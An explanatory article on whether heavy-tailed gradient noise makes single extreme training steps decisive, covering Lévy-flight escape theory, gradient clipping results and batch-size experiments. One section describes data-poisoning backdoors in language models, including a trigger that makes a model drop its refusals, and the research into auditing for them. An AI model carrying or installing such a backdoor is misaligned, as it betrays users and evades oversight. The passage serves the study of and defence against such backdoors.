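# Does heavy-tailed gradient noise make rare training events decisive for what a model learns?

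## Gradient noise, rare events and what it means for one to be decisive

A neural network learns through many thousands of small steps, each of which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The training program computes each step from a random sample of the data. No sample is perfectly representative, so each step contains some random error, called gradient noise. Researchers have traditionally assumed that these errors are mild and mostly cancel out. Since about 2019, some have argued that they are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. If so, a few extreme steps might determine what the finished model does, and anyone trying to explain a harmful behaviour would have to look for those steps as well as for tendencies in the data.

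### How training proceeds

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next in a text. In the notation of Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, the loss over all n examples is the average of the losses on each,

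f(w) = (1/n) Σ fᵢ(w),

where w stands for the weights. The gradient ∇f(w) is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss.

Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would cost far too much. The program instead draws a random batch of examples, averages their gradients into an estimate gₖ, and applies the update rule

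wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η gₖ.

Here k counts the steps and η, the learning rate, sets how far each one goes. The procedure is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The gradient noise at step k is the gap between the estimate and the true gradient:

Uₖ = gₖ − ∇f(wₖ).

If every example has the same chance of entering the batch, this noise averages zero, so it scatters the steps without pushing them in any consistent direction.

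Real training runs are long and use large batches. The run in *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), which trained a multilingual European language model, took 270,000 updates over 1.1 trillion tokens, or about four million tokens per update. Its learning rate peaked at 0.000025. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025) initially used batches of 512 sequences, or 4,194,304 tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model used batches twice that size.

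Developers of large models rarely use the plain update rule. Most add gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold c down to length c. Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, write the operation as

clip(g) = min(c, ‖g‖) · g/‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. With a threshold of 1, a gradient of length 5 keeps its direction and loses four fifths of its length, while a gradient of length 0.8 passes unchanged. The Bielik run had a threshold of 1.0, and so did the experiments in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026). Both also relied on AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. AdamW keeps a running average of recent gradients and a running estimate of their size, and it moves each weight by the average divided by the estimate; it also pulls all weights slightly towards zero. With either device in place,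 an extreme gradient need not produce an extreme update.

### Heavy tails and the tail index

A distribution is heavy-tailed, in the sense that matters here, if its extreme values become rarer only as a power of their size:

Prob(|X| > x) ≈ C · x^(−α) for large x.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller index means more extreme values. At α = 1.5, doubling a deviation makes it about 2.8 times rarer. Under a Gaussian distribution, doubling a deviation from four to eight standard deviations makes it about fifty billion times rarer. In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart define "heavy-tailed" more broadly, as describing any distribution whose tail is heavier than every exponential, and they warn that research communities use the term differently. Some distributions that meet their definition have finite variance, so "heavy-tailed" in a paper's title does not by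 itself imply a small tail index.

When α is below 2, the variance is infinite, and when α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite too. With infinite variance, an estimate of the spread never settles, because a new record value eventually pushes it up again. Infinite variance can only be an idealization for gradient noise. A finite data set contains finitely many possible batches, so at any given weights the noise has a largest possible value and a finite variance. A claim that α is 1.5 therefore describes how the noise behaves across the range of noise sizes that occur in a run.

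The boundary matters because sums of many random terms behave differently on either side of it. When N independent terms come from one distribution with finite variance, the central limit theorem says that their centred sum approaches a Gaussian whose width grows as √N. If the tail index α is below 2, that theorem fails and a generalized version applies instead. The sum then approaches an α-stable distribution, which is heavy-tailed with the same index, and its width grows as N^(1/α), faster than √N.

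Training involves two such sums. The first is within the batch, where the program averages the gradients of many examples. The usual argument for Gaussian gradient noise is that batches are large enough for the central limit theorem to apply. Şimşekli and colleagues object that this argument assumes finite variance. Averaging 512 independent terms shrinks Gaussian noise by a factor of about 23, but shrinks noise with a tail index of 1.5 by a factor of only 8. The second sum runs over all of training, as the noise from each update accumulates in the weights. This is the sum that a single step might come to dominate.

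### The sum and its largest term

The sum of 10,000 independent Gaussian terms with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is typically of order √10,000 = 100. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) derives the approximation √(2 ln N) − ln(ln N) / (2√(2 ln N)) for the maximum of N such terms, which is about 4 here. Removing the largest term therefore changes the sum by only about 4% of its typical size.

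Suppose the terms instead have a tail index of 1.5, still with mean zero. The sum is then of order 10,000^(1/1.5), about 464. Clusel and Bertin (2008) show in *Global fluctuations in physical systems* that the largest term is also of order N^(1/α). The chance that all N terms stay below z is roughly exp(−c′N z^(−α)), where c′ is a constant, and it rises from near 0 to near 1 around z = N^(1/α). So the largest term is also about 464, and deleting it can change the sum completely. The table gives the same comparison for other values of the index, up to constant factors.

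| Distribution of the 10,000 terms | Size of the sum | Size of the largest term |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 100 | 4 |
| Tail index 1.8 | 167 | 167 |
| Tail index 1.5 | 464 | 464 |
| Tail index 1.2 | 2,154 | 2,154 |

The contrast is greater with 270,000 terms, the number of updates in the Bielik run. The largest Gaussian term would be less than 1 per cent of a typical sum, whereas at α = 1.5 the largest term and the sum would both be of order 4,200. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) found gradient noise consistent with an α of about 1.5 in a 70-million-parameter language model, and *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimated values from near 2 down to about 1.2 for different weight matrices of one language model.

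Probabilists call the underlying pattern the principle of a single big jump: when a total of heavy-tailed terms is large, the cause is usually one term. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2018), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, state it for large X as

Prob(x₁ + … + x_N > X) ≈ Prob(max{x₁, …, x_N} > X).

A sum of two terms shows why. Suppose they add up to 10. If each has a density that falls as x^(−2.5), which corresponds to α = 1.5, a split into 9 and 1 is about 13 times as likely as a split into 5 and 5. If both are standard Gaussian, the even split is about nine million times as likely. A large total therefore comes mainly from one term when the tails are heavy, whereas all the terms contribute in the same direction when the tails are light.

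The principle also holds for tail indices above 2, as Vezzani and colleagues point out, but only for unusually large totals. For these indices, a typical total is Gaussian and no single term stands out in it. When α is below 2, a single term is comparable in size to the sum even in typical cases. If gradient noise had an index of 3, for example, one step could dominate in a rare run, but the index would give no reason to expect that in a run picked at random.

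The example may not carry over to training, for two reasons. First, it depends on the terms having a mean of zero. Clusel and Bertin note that for positive terms with α above 1, the sum grows in proportion to N and the largest term becomes negligible. If the mean were 1, the 10,000 terms would add up to roughly 10,000, and a largest term of 464 would be a small part of that. Gradient noise has mean zero, but the true gradient does not, and where it points the same way for thousands of steps, its effect can far exceed that of even the largest jump. Second, the example assumes independent terms. In training, each step changes the point at which the next gradient is computed, and the slope of the loss may pull the weights back after a jump. A jump has a lasting effect only if it carries the weights somewhere from which later steps do not return, for instance into another basin, a region from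 which noiseless training reaches a different minimum.

### Three things that go by the name of a rare event

A "rare event in training" can mean an unlucky batch draw, a rare example in the data, or an instability of the optimizer. Arguments about heavy tails often shift between these meanings.

An unlucky batch draw happens purely by chance. The program picks examples whose gradients point in similar directions, or one whose gradient is enormous, and the batch gradient is far from the true gradient. A different shuffle of the data would not have produced that batch. The tail index of gradient noise describes this kind of event.

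A rare example, such as a document in an unusual language or one that an attacker has planted, is part of the data set, so every complete pass through the data includes it, whatever the order of the batches. Its gradient need not be large. It may change the weights only slightly, but in a direction in which no other example changes them.

An optimizer can become unstable without unusual data or chance. For a loss with a single weight, f(w) = ½hw², where h measures how sharply the loss curves, gradient descent with learning rate η gives wₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)wₖ. With h = 10 and η = 0.3, the factor 1 − ηh is −2, so each step overshoots the minimum, lands twice as far away on the other side and quadruples the loss. This happens even though the gradient is exact. In a real network, such an episode can appear as a loss spike, a sudden rise of the training loss well above its recent level.

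Evidence about one of these is therefore weak evidence about the others. A low tail index shows that extreme draws occur, but not whether the model retains anything from a particular rare document. A successful poisoning attack shows that a few hundred documents can teach a behaviour, perhaps through gradients of ordinary size. A loss spike shows that the optimizer overshot, which can happen with Gaussian noise or no noise.

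Rare events in the data and heavy-tailed gradient noise interact, which is one reason they are easy to confuse, but each link of this kind needs its own evidence. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) found in a controlled benchmark that making extreme inputs more common was enough to produce heavy-tailed gradient noise, so a heavy tail in the noise may come from the data. Bad data can also disrupt the optimizer. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) found that inserting meaningless tokens into the training text made the loss more likely to diverge than overwriting existing tokens with them, even with AdamW and gradient clipping at 1.0.

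### When is an event decisive?

A large event isn't necessarily decisive, because later training may undo its effect, and a small event can be decisive when training is closely balanced between outcomes. Two tests distinguish an event's size from its effect on what the model learns.

The removal test repeats training without the event, keeping the starting weights, data order and other settings the same. A batch draw can be removed by skipping the update or substituting another batch, a rare example by deleting it from the data, and an instability by taking smaller steps through the episode. If the finished model behaves differently, the event made a difference in that run. But even a small change to one update changes all the weights that follow, so the fair comparison is with a run that removes an ordinary update instead.

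The rerun test repeats all of training with a new data order and new starting weights to see whether the behaviour comes back. It measures how much the outcome depended on chance, but cannot identify which chance event was responsible. The two tests are most informative together.

| | Behaviour returns in reruns | Behaviour differs between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal changes it** | The event recurs in every run, as a rare example does | A single accident decided the outcome |
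| **Removal does not change it** | The data and settings as a whole fix the outcome | Chance matters, but through many events together |

The strong claim about heavy tails, that one extreme draw determines what a model learns, belongs in the upper right cell. Differences between reruns do not establish it on their own, because many small Gaussian errors could add up to produce them too. The removal test can miss the influence of examples that resemble many others, since deleting one may change nothing even though deleting them all would. Its result can therefore depend on whether it removes one example or a group.

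Both tests need a definite behaviour to look at, and backdoors are convenient for this. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker can install one by planting texts, called poisoned examples, in the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not.

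Developers want models to refuse harmful requests, and they train them to do so mostly after pretraining, by fine-tuning them on further examples. A backdoor can target this behaviour, so that the model refuses harmful requests until a trigger appears and then complies.

Auditing training data means searching it for examples that account for a behaviour or might cause one, sometimes using attribution methods, which estimate how the model would change without given examples. An audit can find a planted document. But if the behaviour came from an unlucky draw, the data may contain nothing to find, because the same documents in another order would have produced a different model.

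Researchers disagree about which cell of the table describes real training. Şimşekli and colleagues model SGD as a Lévy flight, a motion with sudden jumps, in which one extreme draw of noise can move the network from one basin to another. Others hold that the noise averages out over a long run, so no single draw has much influence and the data and settings determine the result. A third view is that rare examples matter, but through many updates of ordinary size. This fits the conjecture of Souly and colleagues that a model must take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data before it learns the attack.

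## The case that rare jumps decide where training ends

Kramers' escape problem, from statistical physics, concerns how long random noise takes to push a particle out of a well. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes its use for SGD, with the weights as the particle and a basin as the well. The case for rare jumps is that heavy-tailed noise can throw the weights out of a basin in one step, whereas Gaussian noise gets them over the edge only through a long run of small pushes in the same direction. If training ends before the weights leave the new basin, that one step has determined which minimum the finished model is near.

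### Climbing out and jumping out

Şimşekli and colleagues assume that each coordinate of the gradient noise follows a symmetric α-stable distribution, which is heavy-tailed for α below 2 and Gaussian at α = 2. When the learning rate η is small, the updates approximate a stochastic differential equation,

dw = −∇f(w) dt + ε dL, with ε = η^((α−1)/α) σ,

where σ is the scale of the noise. The first term moves the weights down the slope of the loss. The second adds noise from a Lévy motion L, a random path with independent increments. At α = 2 the path is continuous and the equation describes ordinary Brownian motion on a slope. Below 2 the path makes sudden jumps, and the equation is a Lévy-flight model of training.

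Under Gaussian noise, the weights must climb the barrier around the basin to escape, and the time this takes grows as e^(2H/ε²), where H is the barrier's height. Under heavy-tailed noise, jumps longer than a distance a arrive at a rate proportional to (ε/a)^α. If the nearest edge of the basin is a distance a from the minimum, the escape time is therefore proportional to (a/ε)^α. It doesn't depend on the barrier's height, because a jump skips the points in between.

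When the noise is weak, escape takes far longer under Gaussian noise than under heavy-tailed noise. For a barrier of height 1, halving the noise level ε from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the Gaussian escape time from about 3,000 to about 80 trillion, ignoring constant factors. With heavy-tailed noise at α = 1.5, the same change makes the time for a jump only 2.8 times as long.

By contrast, the width of a basin affects how much time a jumping process spends in it. Şimşekli and colleagues analyze a case with two basins separated by a single barrier. In the long run, the process divides its time between them in the ratio (m₂/m₁)^α, where m₁ and m₂ are the distances of the two minima from the barrier. At α = 1.5, the weights spend 2.8 times as long in a basin that is twice as wide as the other.

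Chance also determines which basin a run jumps to. From a given minimum, the probability of landing in a basin that lies between distances p and q is proportional to p^(−α) − q^(−α). At α = 1.5, a jump is about four times as likely to land in a basin between distances 1 and 2 as in one between 2 and 3 on the same side. Some jumps still skip the nearer basin and land directly in the farther one. Two runs that start in the same basin can therefore end in different ones because of a single random draw in each.

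Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning*, extended the model to many dimensions and to Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on. They found an escape time of order ε^(−α)/m, where m measures the set of jumps that lead out of the basin. In their analysis, Adam escapes more slowly than SGD because its running average of gradients lightens the tails of the noise, and its rescaling of each weight's step evens out noise that SGD would concentrate in a few directions.

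Many researchers believe that SGD tends to settle in wide minima, and that models there do better on new data. The Lévy-flight model is appealing partly because it lets SGD move from one basin to another in a realistic number of steps, whereas a Gaussian model with equal noise in all directions would need far more than any real run has. But this only counts against the simplest Gaussian model. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists results in which two other kinds of noise favour escape from sharp minima without needing a big jump: noise that is stronger in the directions where the loss curves most, and noise that grows with the loss.

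Şimşekli and colleagues also report what looks like a jump. In a nine-layer fully connected image classifier, the estimated tail index fell quickly during roughly the first 1,000 updates. When it reached its lowest value, accuracy dropped suddenly and then recovered, and the index stayed steady afterwards. The timing fits the model, but the researchers could not tell from their analysis whether the weights had entered a different basin or only another part of the same one. The claim about where training ends depends on that distinction.

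### Heavy tails from light-tailed data

The Lévy-flight model takes heavy-tailed noise as given. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, showed that training can produce heavy tails by itself, even when the data have none. They studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y from inputs a. With one weight x and one example per batch, the SGD update is

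x ← (1 − ηa²) x + ηay.

The first factor changes with every example. Its absolute value is usually below 1, which shrinks the weight. But with η = 0.5, an input of 3 makes the factor −3.5, so that step enlarges the weight instead. With many weights and larger batches, the factor becomes a random matrix, and each training step multiplies the weights by a new one.

Repeated random multiplication turns mild randomness into a power law. Suppose each step doubles the distance from the minimum with probability 1/4 and halves it with probability 3/4, while a little fresh noise keeps the distance from shrinking to zero. Getting twice as far out takes one more doubling than halving, and distances that large are three times rarer. The distance therefore has a power-law tail with index log₂ 3, about 1.58. In general, the index is the positive α for which the factor's size raised to the power α averages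 1. Here, (1/4) · 2^α + (3/4) · 2^(−α) = 1 gives the same answer.

For Gaussian inputs, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues proved that the tail index of the weights falls as the learning rate rises and grows with the batch size. The variance becomes infinite when the learning rate reaches

η = 2B / (σ²(d + B + 1)),

where B is the batch size, d the number of weights and σ² now the variance of the inputs. With 100 weights and unit variance, the threshold is about 0.09 for batches of 5 and 0.33 for batches of 20. In simulations with 100 weights, the index followed the ratio of learning rate to batch size closely, and for large ratios it fell below 1.

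The proof covers linear regression in which SGD uses each example once. The evidence for neural networks is weaker. In an 11-layer image classifier with ten million weights, the estimated tail index fell as the ratio rose in layers 2 to 8, but some other layers looked Gaussian at every setting. The implications for language models are unclear. These models use very large batches, which should make the tails lighter, but they also have vastly more weights, which makes the tails heavier in the regression result. When the researchers repeated the regression simulation with RMSProp, an optimizer that rescales steps much as AdamW does, most of the estimates were near 2, so the heavy tails had largely disappeared.

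This mechanism strengthens the case in one respect. In the regression result, tails are heavier where the loss curves more sharply, and Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues infer that SGD should escape from sharp minima more easily. But the mechanism can also produce heavy-tailed weights without any single step standing out, although the argument for rare jumps tends to link the two. In the doubling example, no step more than doubles the distance. The weight gets far out through a run of doublings, and removing any one of them would only halve the final distance.

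Jiao and Keller-Ressel (2024), in *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent*, approximate SGD for linear regression by an equation in which the noise at any given weights is Gaussian but grows with the loss. Brownian motion drives this equation, so its path has no jumps, yet the weights end up with a heavy-tailed distribution. Its tail index again rises with batch size and falls with learning rate. In their experiments, a Student t-distribution fitted the weights of SGD better than the α-stable distributions of the earlier work. Inferring jumps from heavy tails therefore requires measuring the noise in individual updates, not just the spread of the weights across runs. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls the α-stable description of that noise "actively debated".

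### One jump without clipping, several with it

Clipping would seem to rule out escape by a single jump. Wang and Rhee gave the fullest account of what happens instead. In their 2025 model an update is

w ← w + φ_b(−η∇f(w) + ησ(w)Z),

where Z is random noise with a tail index α above 1, σ(w) lets the size and direction of the noise depend on the weights, and φ_b shortens any update longer than b to length b. They assume that the loss has a finite number of minima, each with its own basin, and that the noise can point in any direction.

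Without clipping, escape takes on the order of 1/η^α steps, and a single disproportionately large draw almost always causes it. This agrees with the Lévy-flight model, where one unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps and the escape time of 1/ε^α also comes to about 1/η^α steps.

With clipping, no update can travel farther than b. Let J be the smallest number of jumps of length at most b that can take the weights from the minimum to the outside of the basin. On a line, J is the distance to the nearest edge divided by b, rounded up. In more dimensions it can be smaller, because the slope may carry the weights part of the way between jumps. Wang and Rhee show that an escape takes a number of steps of order

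1/η^(J(α−1)+1),

and that almost every escape consists of exactly J big jumps. Their proof builds on the exit-time results of *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (2023).

A rough calculation explains the exponent. To move the weights by a fixed distance in one step, the noise must be of size 1/η, which has probability about η^α. The wait for the first jump is therefore about 1/η^α steps. The slope then pulls the weights back over about 1/η steps. The next jump must come within that window, which has probability about η^α · (1/η) = η^(α−1), so each extra jump multiplies the wait by 1/η^(α−1). The table gives the result for α = 1.5 and η = 0.001, leaving out constant factors.

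| Jumps needed (J) | Order of the escape time | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | η^(−1.5) | 32,000 |
| 2 | η^(−2) | 1 million |
| 3 | η^(−2.5) | 32 million |

The time in the first row is of the same order as the time without clipping. As Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021) explain in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise*, clipping hardly slows the escape from a narrow basin, and only wide basins become much harder to leave. The clipping threshold can also change where an escape leads. In one of their examples, a minimum lies 0.6 from the left edge of its basin and 0.9 from the right edge. Two jumps can cross either edge if the threshold is 0.5, but only the left edge if it is 0.4.

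The theorem holds for any α above 1, so it does not require infinite variance. But escape times grow quickly as the tails get lighter. At α = 3 and η = 0.001, even an escape that needs only one jump takes about a billion steps. The theory matters in practice only if gradient noise in real networks has a small tail index, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

*First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (Wang and Rhee, 2026) extends the exit-time result to noise whose whole distribution can change with the weights. This brings the theory closer to training, where each example's gradient changes as the network learns. For small η, the escape time follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of escaping a basin in the next thousand steps does not depend on how long training has already stayed there.

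### When would a jump be decisive?

In this model, a jump can pass both the removal test and the rerun test. Suppose α = 1.5, η = 0.001 and training lasts 100,000 steps. If the weights start in a basin with J = 2, the typical escape time is a million steps, so about one run in ten escapes before training ends. In such a run, two extreme updates within about 1,000 steps of each other move the weights out of the basin. If either update were removed, the weights would most likely stay in the basin, as they would in most reruns from the same starting point.

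This depends heavily on the length of the run. In a much shorter run there is probably no escape, and in a much longer one there are many, each of which undoes the effect of the last. Wang and Rhee's main theorem covers the longer runs. As η shrinks and the run grows long enough, clipped training spends almost all its time in the basins with the largest J, provided that the weights can get from every basin to every other by typical escapes. If one basin is wider by this measure than all the others, training almost certainly ends there. Removing a particular jump would change when and how the weights get there, but would have almost no effect on which basin they end in.

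The theorem that seems to best support the case for rare jumps also limits it. Heavy-tailed noise makes movement between basins possible, but in a long clipped run the shape of the loss determines where the weights end up. Without clipping, chance plays a larger role, because the weights keep visiting all the basins and training ends in whichever one they occupy when it stops. The last jump before the end determines which basin that is, and it need not be the largest jump.

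The model's clipping also differs from the usual kind. Its threshold b limits the length of the update and stays fixed as the learning rate η shrinks, whereas developers usually limit the length of the gradient before multiplying it by η. With plain SGD, a gradient threshold of 1 and η = 0.001, no update can be longer than 0.001. If the slope gave no help, the weights would need at least 500 updates to leave a basin whose edge is 0.5 away. The theorem does not cover this case, because the largest possible update shrinks with the learning rate. But its reasoning suggests that escape would take hundreds of updates in nearly the same direction, which is much more like a gradual climb than a jump.

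### Simulations and injected noise

Wang and Rhee illustrate the theorem with a one-weight loss that has four minima. Two basins are narrow, with an edge about 0.21 from the minimum, and the other two are about three times as wide. With clipping at b = 0.5, a single jump can leave a narrow basin, but leaving a wide one takes at least two. They set η = 0.001, drew noise with a tail index of 1.2 and ran each method ten times for ten million steps, always starting in a narrow basin.

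Without clipping, the weight moved among all four minima and spent substantial time at each, but with clipping it spent almost all its time at the two wide ones. Under Gaussian noise, it stayed in the narrow basin where it started, with or without clipping. In a related simulation, Wang and colleagues measured how long the weight took to leave one of the wide basins at various clipping thresholds and learning rates. The average escape times followed the predicted powers of η, although some of the slowest runs reached the 50-million-step limit without escaping.

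The simulations confirm the theory on a loss built to satisfy the theory's assumptions. The neural-network experiments are a different kind of test, because Wang and Rhee added heavy-tailed noise to the training themselves. They estimated the gradient noise as the difference between a small-batch and a large-batch gradient, multiplied it by a random number drawn from a distribution with a tail index of 1.4, added the result to an ordinary gradient and clipped the update. They compared this method with plain SGD, SGD with clipping, and SGD with the added noise but no clipping on three image-classification tasks. The table shows average test accuracy over five runs, using the first of two versions of their method.

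| Training method | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-batch SGD | 68.9% | 85.9% | 74.5% |
| With clipping only | 68.4% | 86.0% | 74.2% |
| With injected noise only | 52.5% | 30.5% | 40.1% |
| With injected noise and clipping | 69.6% | 88.3% | 76.2% |

The combination did best, most clearly on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It also reached much flatter minima there, where small random changes to the final weights altered the loss by 0.0023 on average, compared with 0.041 for small-batch SGD. The researchers ended their own method's runs with 5,000 large-batch steps without injected noise, which may explain part of the gain.

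In the second row, which is more relevant to ordinary training, clipping by itself made almost no difference. Wang and Rhee explain that clipping has little effect when no single update is very large, so the natural noise in these tasks apparently did not produce the jumps that the theory is about. This is some evidence against the view that such jumps decide the outcome of normal runs, at least for small image classifiers.

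A second experiment combined the method with Adam on larger image classifiers. After every Adam step, the researchers took another step with injected noise and clipping. Accuracy rose in all six settings, including from 75.4% to 78.2% for one network on CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset. The baseline was Adam alone, so the extra steps may have helped even without the heavy tails.

Both experiments support using heavy-tailed noise as a training technique. They do not identify any update that moved a network into another basin, and they report only accuracy and sharpness as outcomes.

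### From basins to behaviours

An auditor wants to know about a model's behaviours, but the theorems describe positions in weight space. The argument needs several further assumptions to connect the two.

The results hold in the limit as the learning rate η goes to zero, with the shape of the loss held fixed. Real training uses a nonzero learning rate, usually changes it along the way, and stops after a set number of steps. The theorems give no bound on how small η must be for the limit to be a good approximation. They also assume well-separated minima, with the loss rising in every direction around each. Şimşekli and colleagues acknowledge that the minima of real networks have many nearly flat directions and that the theory of escape had not yet been extended to such minima. Along a flat direction, the weights can drift a long way through ordinary steps without meeting a barrier.

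Timing is also a problem. Şimşekli and colleagues cite evidence that SGD crosses barriers only at the very start of training, if at all, and the jump in their experiment came early. A language model learns to refuse harmful requests mostly in fine-tuning, which comes much later. An early jump might still affect how easily the model learns to refuse, or fine-tuning might have its own unstable early phase, but the Lévy-flight results don't establish either.

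Even a confirmed move to a new basin might leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes a network's weights but none of its outputs. A network therefore has a great many equivalent minima, and a jump from one of these to another would make no difference to users.

Conversely, two models in the same basin may behave differently. A basin's shape depends on the loss over all the training data, and rare inputs contribute very little to that loss. If 250 documents out of ten million contain a backdoor trigger, they make up one part in 40,000 of the average loss. A model could acquire the backdoor by moving a short way within a wide basin. If no training example contains the trigger, the training loss does not depend on how the model responds to the trigger. The theory's main prediction, a preference for wide basins, then gives no reason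 to expect one response over another.

Researchers could in principle test this argument directly. They could save the weights just before and just after an extreme update, continue training from both copies with the exact gradient, and see whether they reach different minima. They could then check whether the two models differ in whether they have a backdoor or refuse a request. If they did, and pairs saved around ordinary updates did not, the jump would have decided the behaviour in that run.

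## The case that gradient noise averages out

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) varied the batch size, since larger batches give less gradient noise. They concluded that when a model sees each example only once, noise makes training slower and less steady but does not change where it is heading. This is evidence that extreme updates don't decide where training ends, because if they did, noisier runs should often end somewhere different from less noisy ones.

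### The fork in the road and the golden path

Vyas and colleagues contrast two pictures of training. In the "fork in the road", high-noise and low-noise runs enter different regions and learn different functions, and reducing the noise later cannot undo the split. In the "golden path", both follow the route that noiseless gradient descent would take, and the high-noise run fluctuates around it. If its noise is reduced, the model should soon reach the same loss as a model trained with low noise from the start, and make similar predictions. The golden path hypothesis covers loss and predictions but not weights, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

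The researchers propose the golden path only for one-pass training, which has been the usual way to pretrain language models. In a single pass, every batch is a fresh sample, so the average gradient points towards lower loss on new data. When training repeats a fixed data set many times, the average gradient points towards lower loss on those examples, and following it exactly can mean fitting their accidental features. Noise may then help by keeping training from following it exactly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because weight decay, another common remedy for overfitting, still lowered the test loss in one of their one-pass experiments.

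They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on five million synthetic images called CIFAR-5m; ConvNext-T, a newer classifier, on ImageNet photographs; and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the web text collection C4. For the many-pass runs, they cut the data to 50,000 images, 128,000 images and about 100 million tokens, respectively. In these runs, large batches did better at first but then stopped improving, and small batches overtook them. In the one-pass runs, large batches stayed ahead at every step. But a large batch uses more data per step, and on CIFAR-5m the larger batches did worse for the same number of examples. The ImageNet runs were only approximately one-pass, since they went through the photographs ten times with random crops and flips.

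*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* confirms that noise can help when data repeat. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on one billion tokens, the best validation loss was 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences and 3.124 with batches of 512. Batches of 16 did worse than 64, so more noise was not always better. The golden-path hypothesis may not apply to pretraining on repeated data, which is becoming more common as developers run short of good text, or to fine-tuning, which often repeats a small data set.

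### Changing the noise partway through

The one-pass results alone don't show whether noise only slows learning or also changes what the model learns, because a run with less noise might do better by reaching a better solution. To test this, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then raised the batch size to 512. The loss fell sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 throughout, shifted to the right. The noisy phase had delayed the model's progress but had not prevented it from reaching the same loss later. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, the curves matched without any shift. Lowering the batch size partway through made the loss jump and then follow the curve of the noisier run.

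This is hard to reconcile with a noisy run stuck in a worse basin. But a run that had jumped to a different, equally good basin would also have the same loss, so the researchers compared the models' predictions as well. For each input they computed the total variation distance between the two models' output probabilities,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that do not overlap. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5, the distance is 0.2. They averaged this over test data, using 32,000 samples for the language models.

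After the batch size increased, the model differed from a low-noise model with the same loss about as much as two independently trained low-noise models differed from each other. Without the increase, it differed more. The CIFAR-5m experiment, which raised the batch size from 32 to 512 after 1,500 of 12,000 steps, gave the same result, even when all runs started from identical weights.

So on average, the extra noise left no lasting difference beyond the one that already exists between low-noise runs. But the low-noise runs still had noise. Raising the batch size from 64 to 512 sequences shrinks Gaussian noise by a factor of 2.8, but noise with a tail index of 1.5 by a factor of only 2. Any extreme draws that occur at both batch sizes would be part of the baseline.

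### Larger language models

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) later repeated the loss experiment on a much larger scale in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, training language models with up to 1.1 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. In one run they raised the batch size in stages, from 640 to 1,280, 1,920 and 2,560 sequences. After each increase, the loss soon joined the curve of a run that had used the new size from the start. They compared only losses, so their experiments don't show whether the models also made the same predictions.

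One explanation of the effect uses a Gaussian model of SGD on linear regression, in which the influence of noise on the loss fades with the time t since it occurred, as t^(−(2−1/β)). The exponent β describes how quickly the curvature of the loss falls off from one direction to the next. At β = 1.5, noise from 1,000 units of time ago affects the loss about one ten-thousandth as much as fresh noise. The derivation is for plain SGD with a constant learning rate, not for AdamW.

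In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training from checkpoints of OLMo language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, trying several batch sizes at each checkpoint. They looked for the largest batch size whose loss, after two billion more tokens, was within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. This size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model, doubling the batch size twice during training. It reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps, so removing much of the noise did not harm the average loss.

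Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, report a result that is compatible with the golden-path experiments, though it seems to conflict with them. They raised the batch size sixteenfold during pretraining, from 128,000 to 2 million tokens, and over the next 8% of training the loss stayed above that of a small-batch run. They compared the runs after equal amounts of data, when the large-batch run had taken only a sixteenth as many steps since the switch, whereas the golden-path experiments compare runs by steps or at equal loss.

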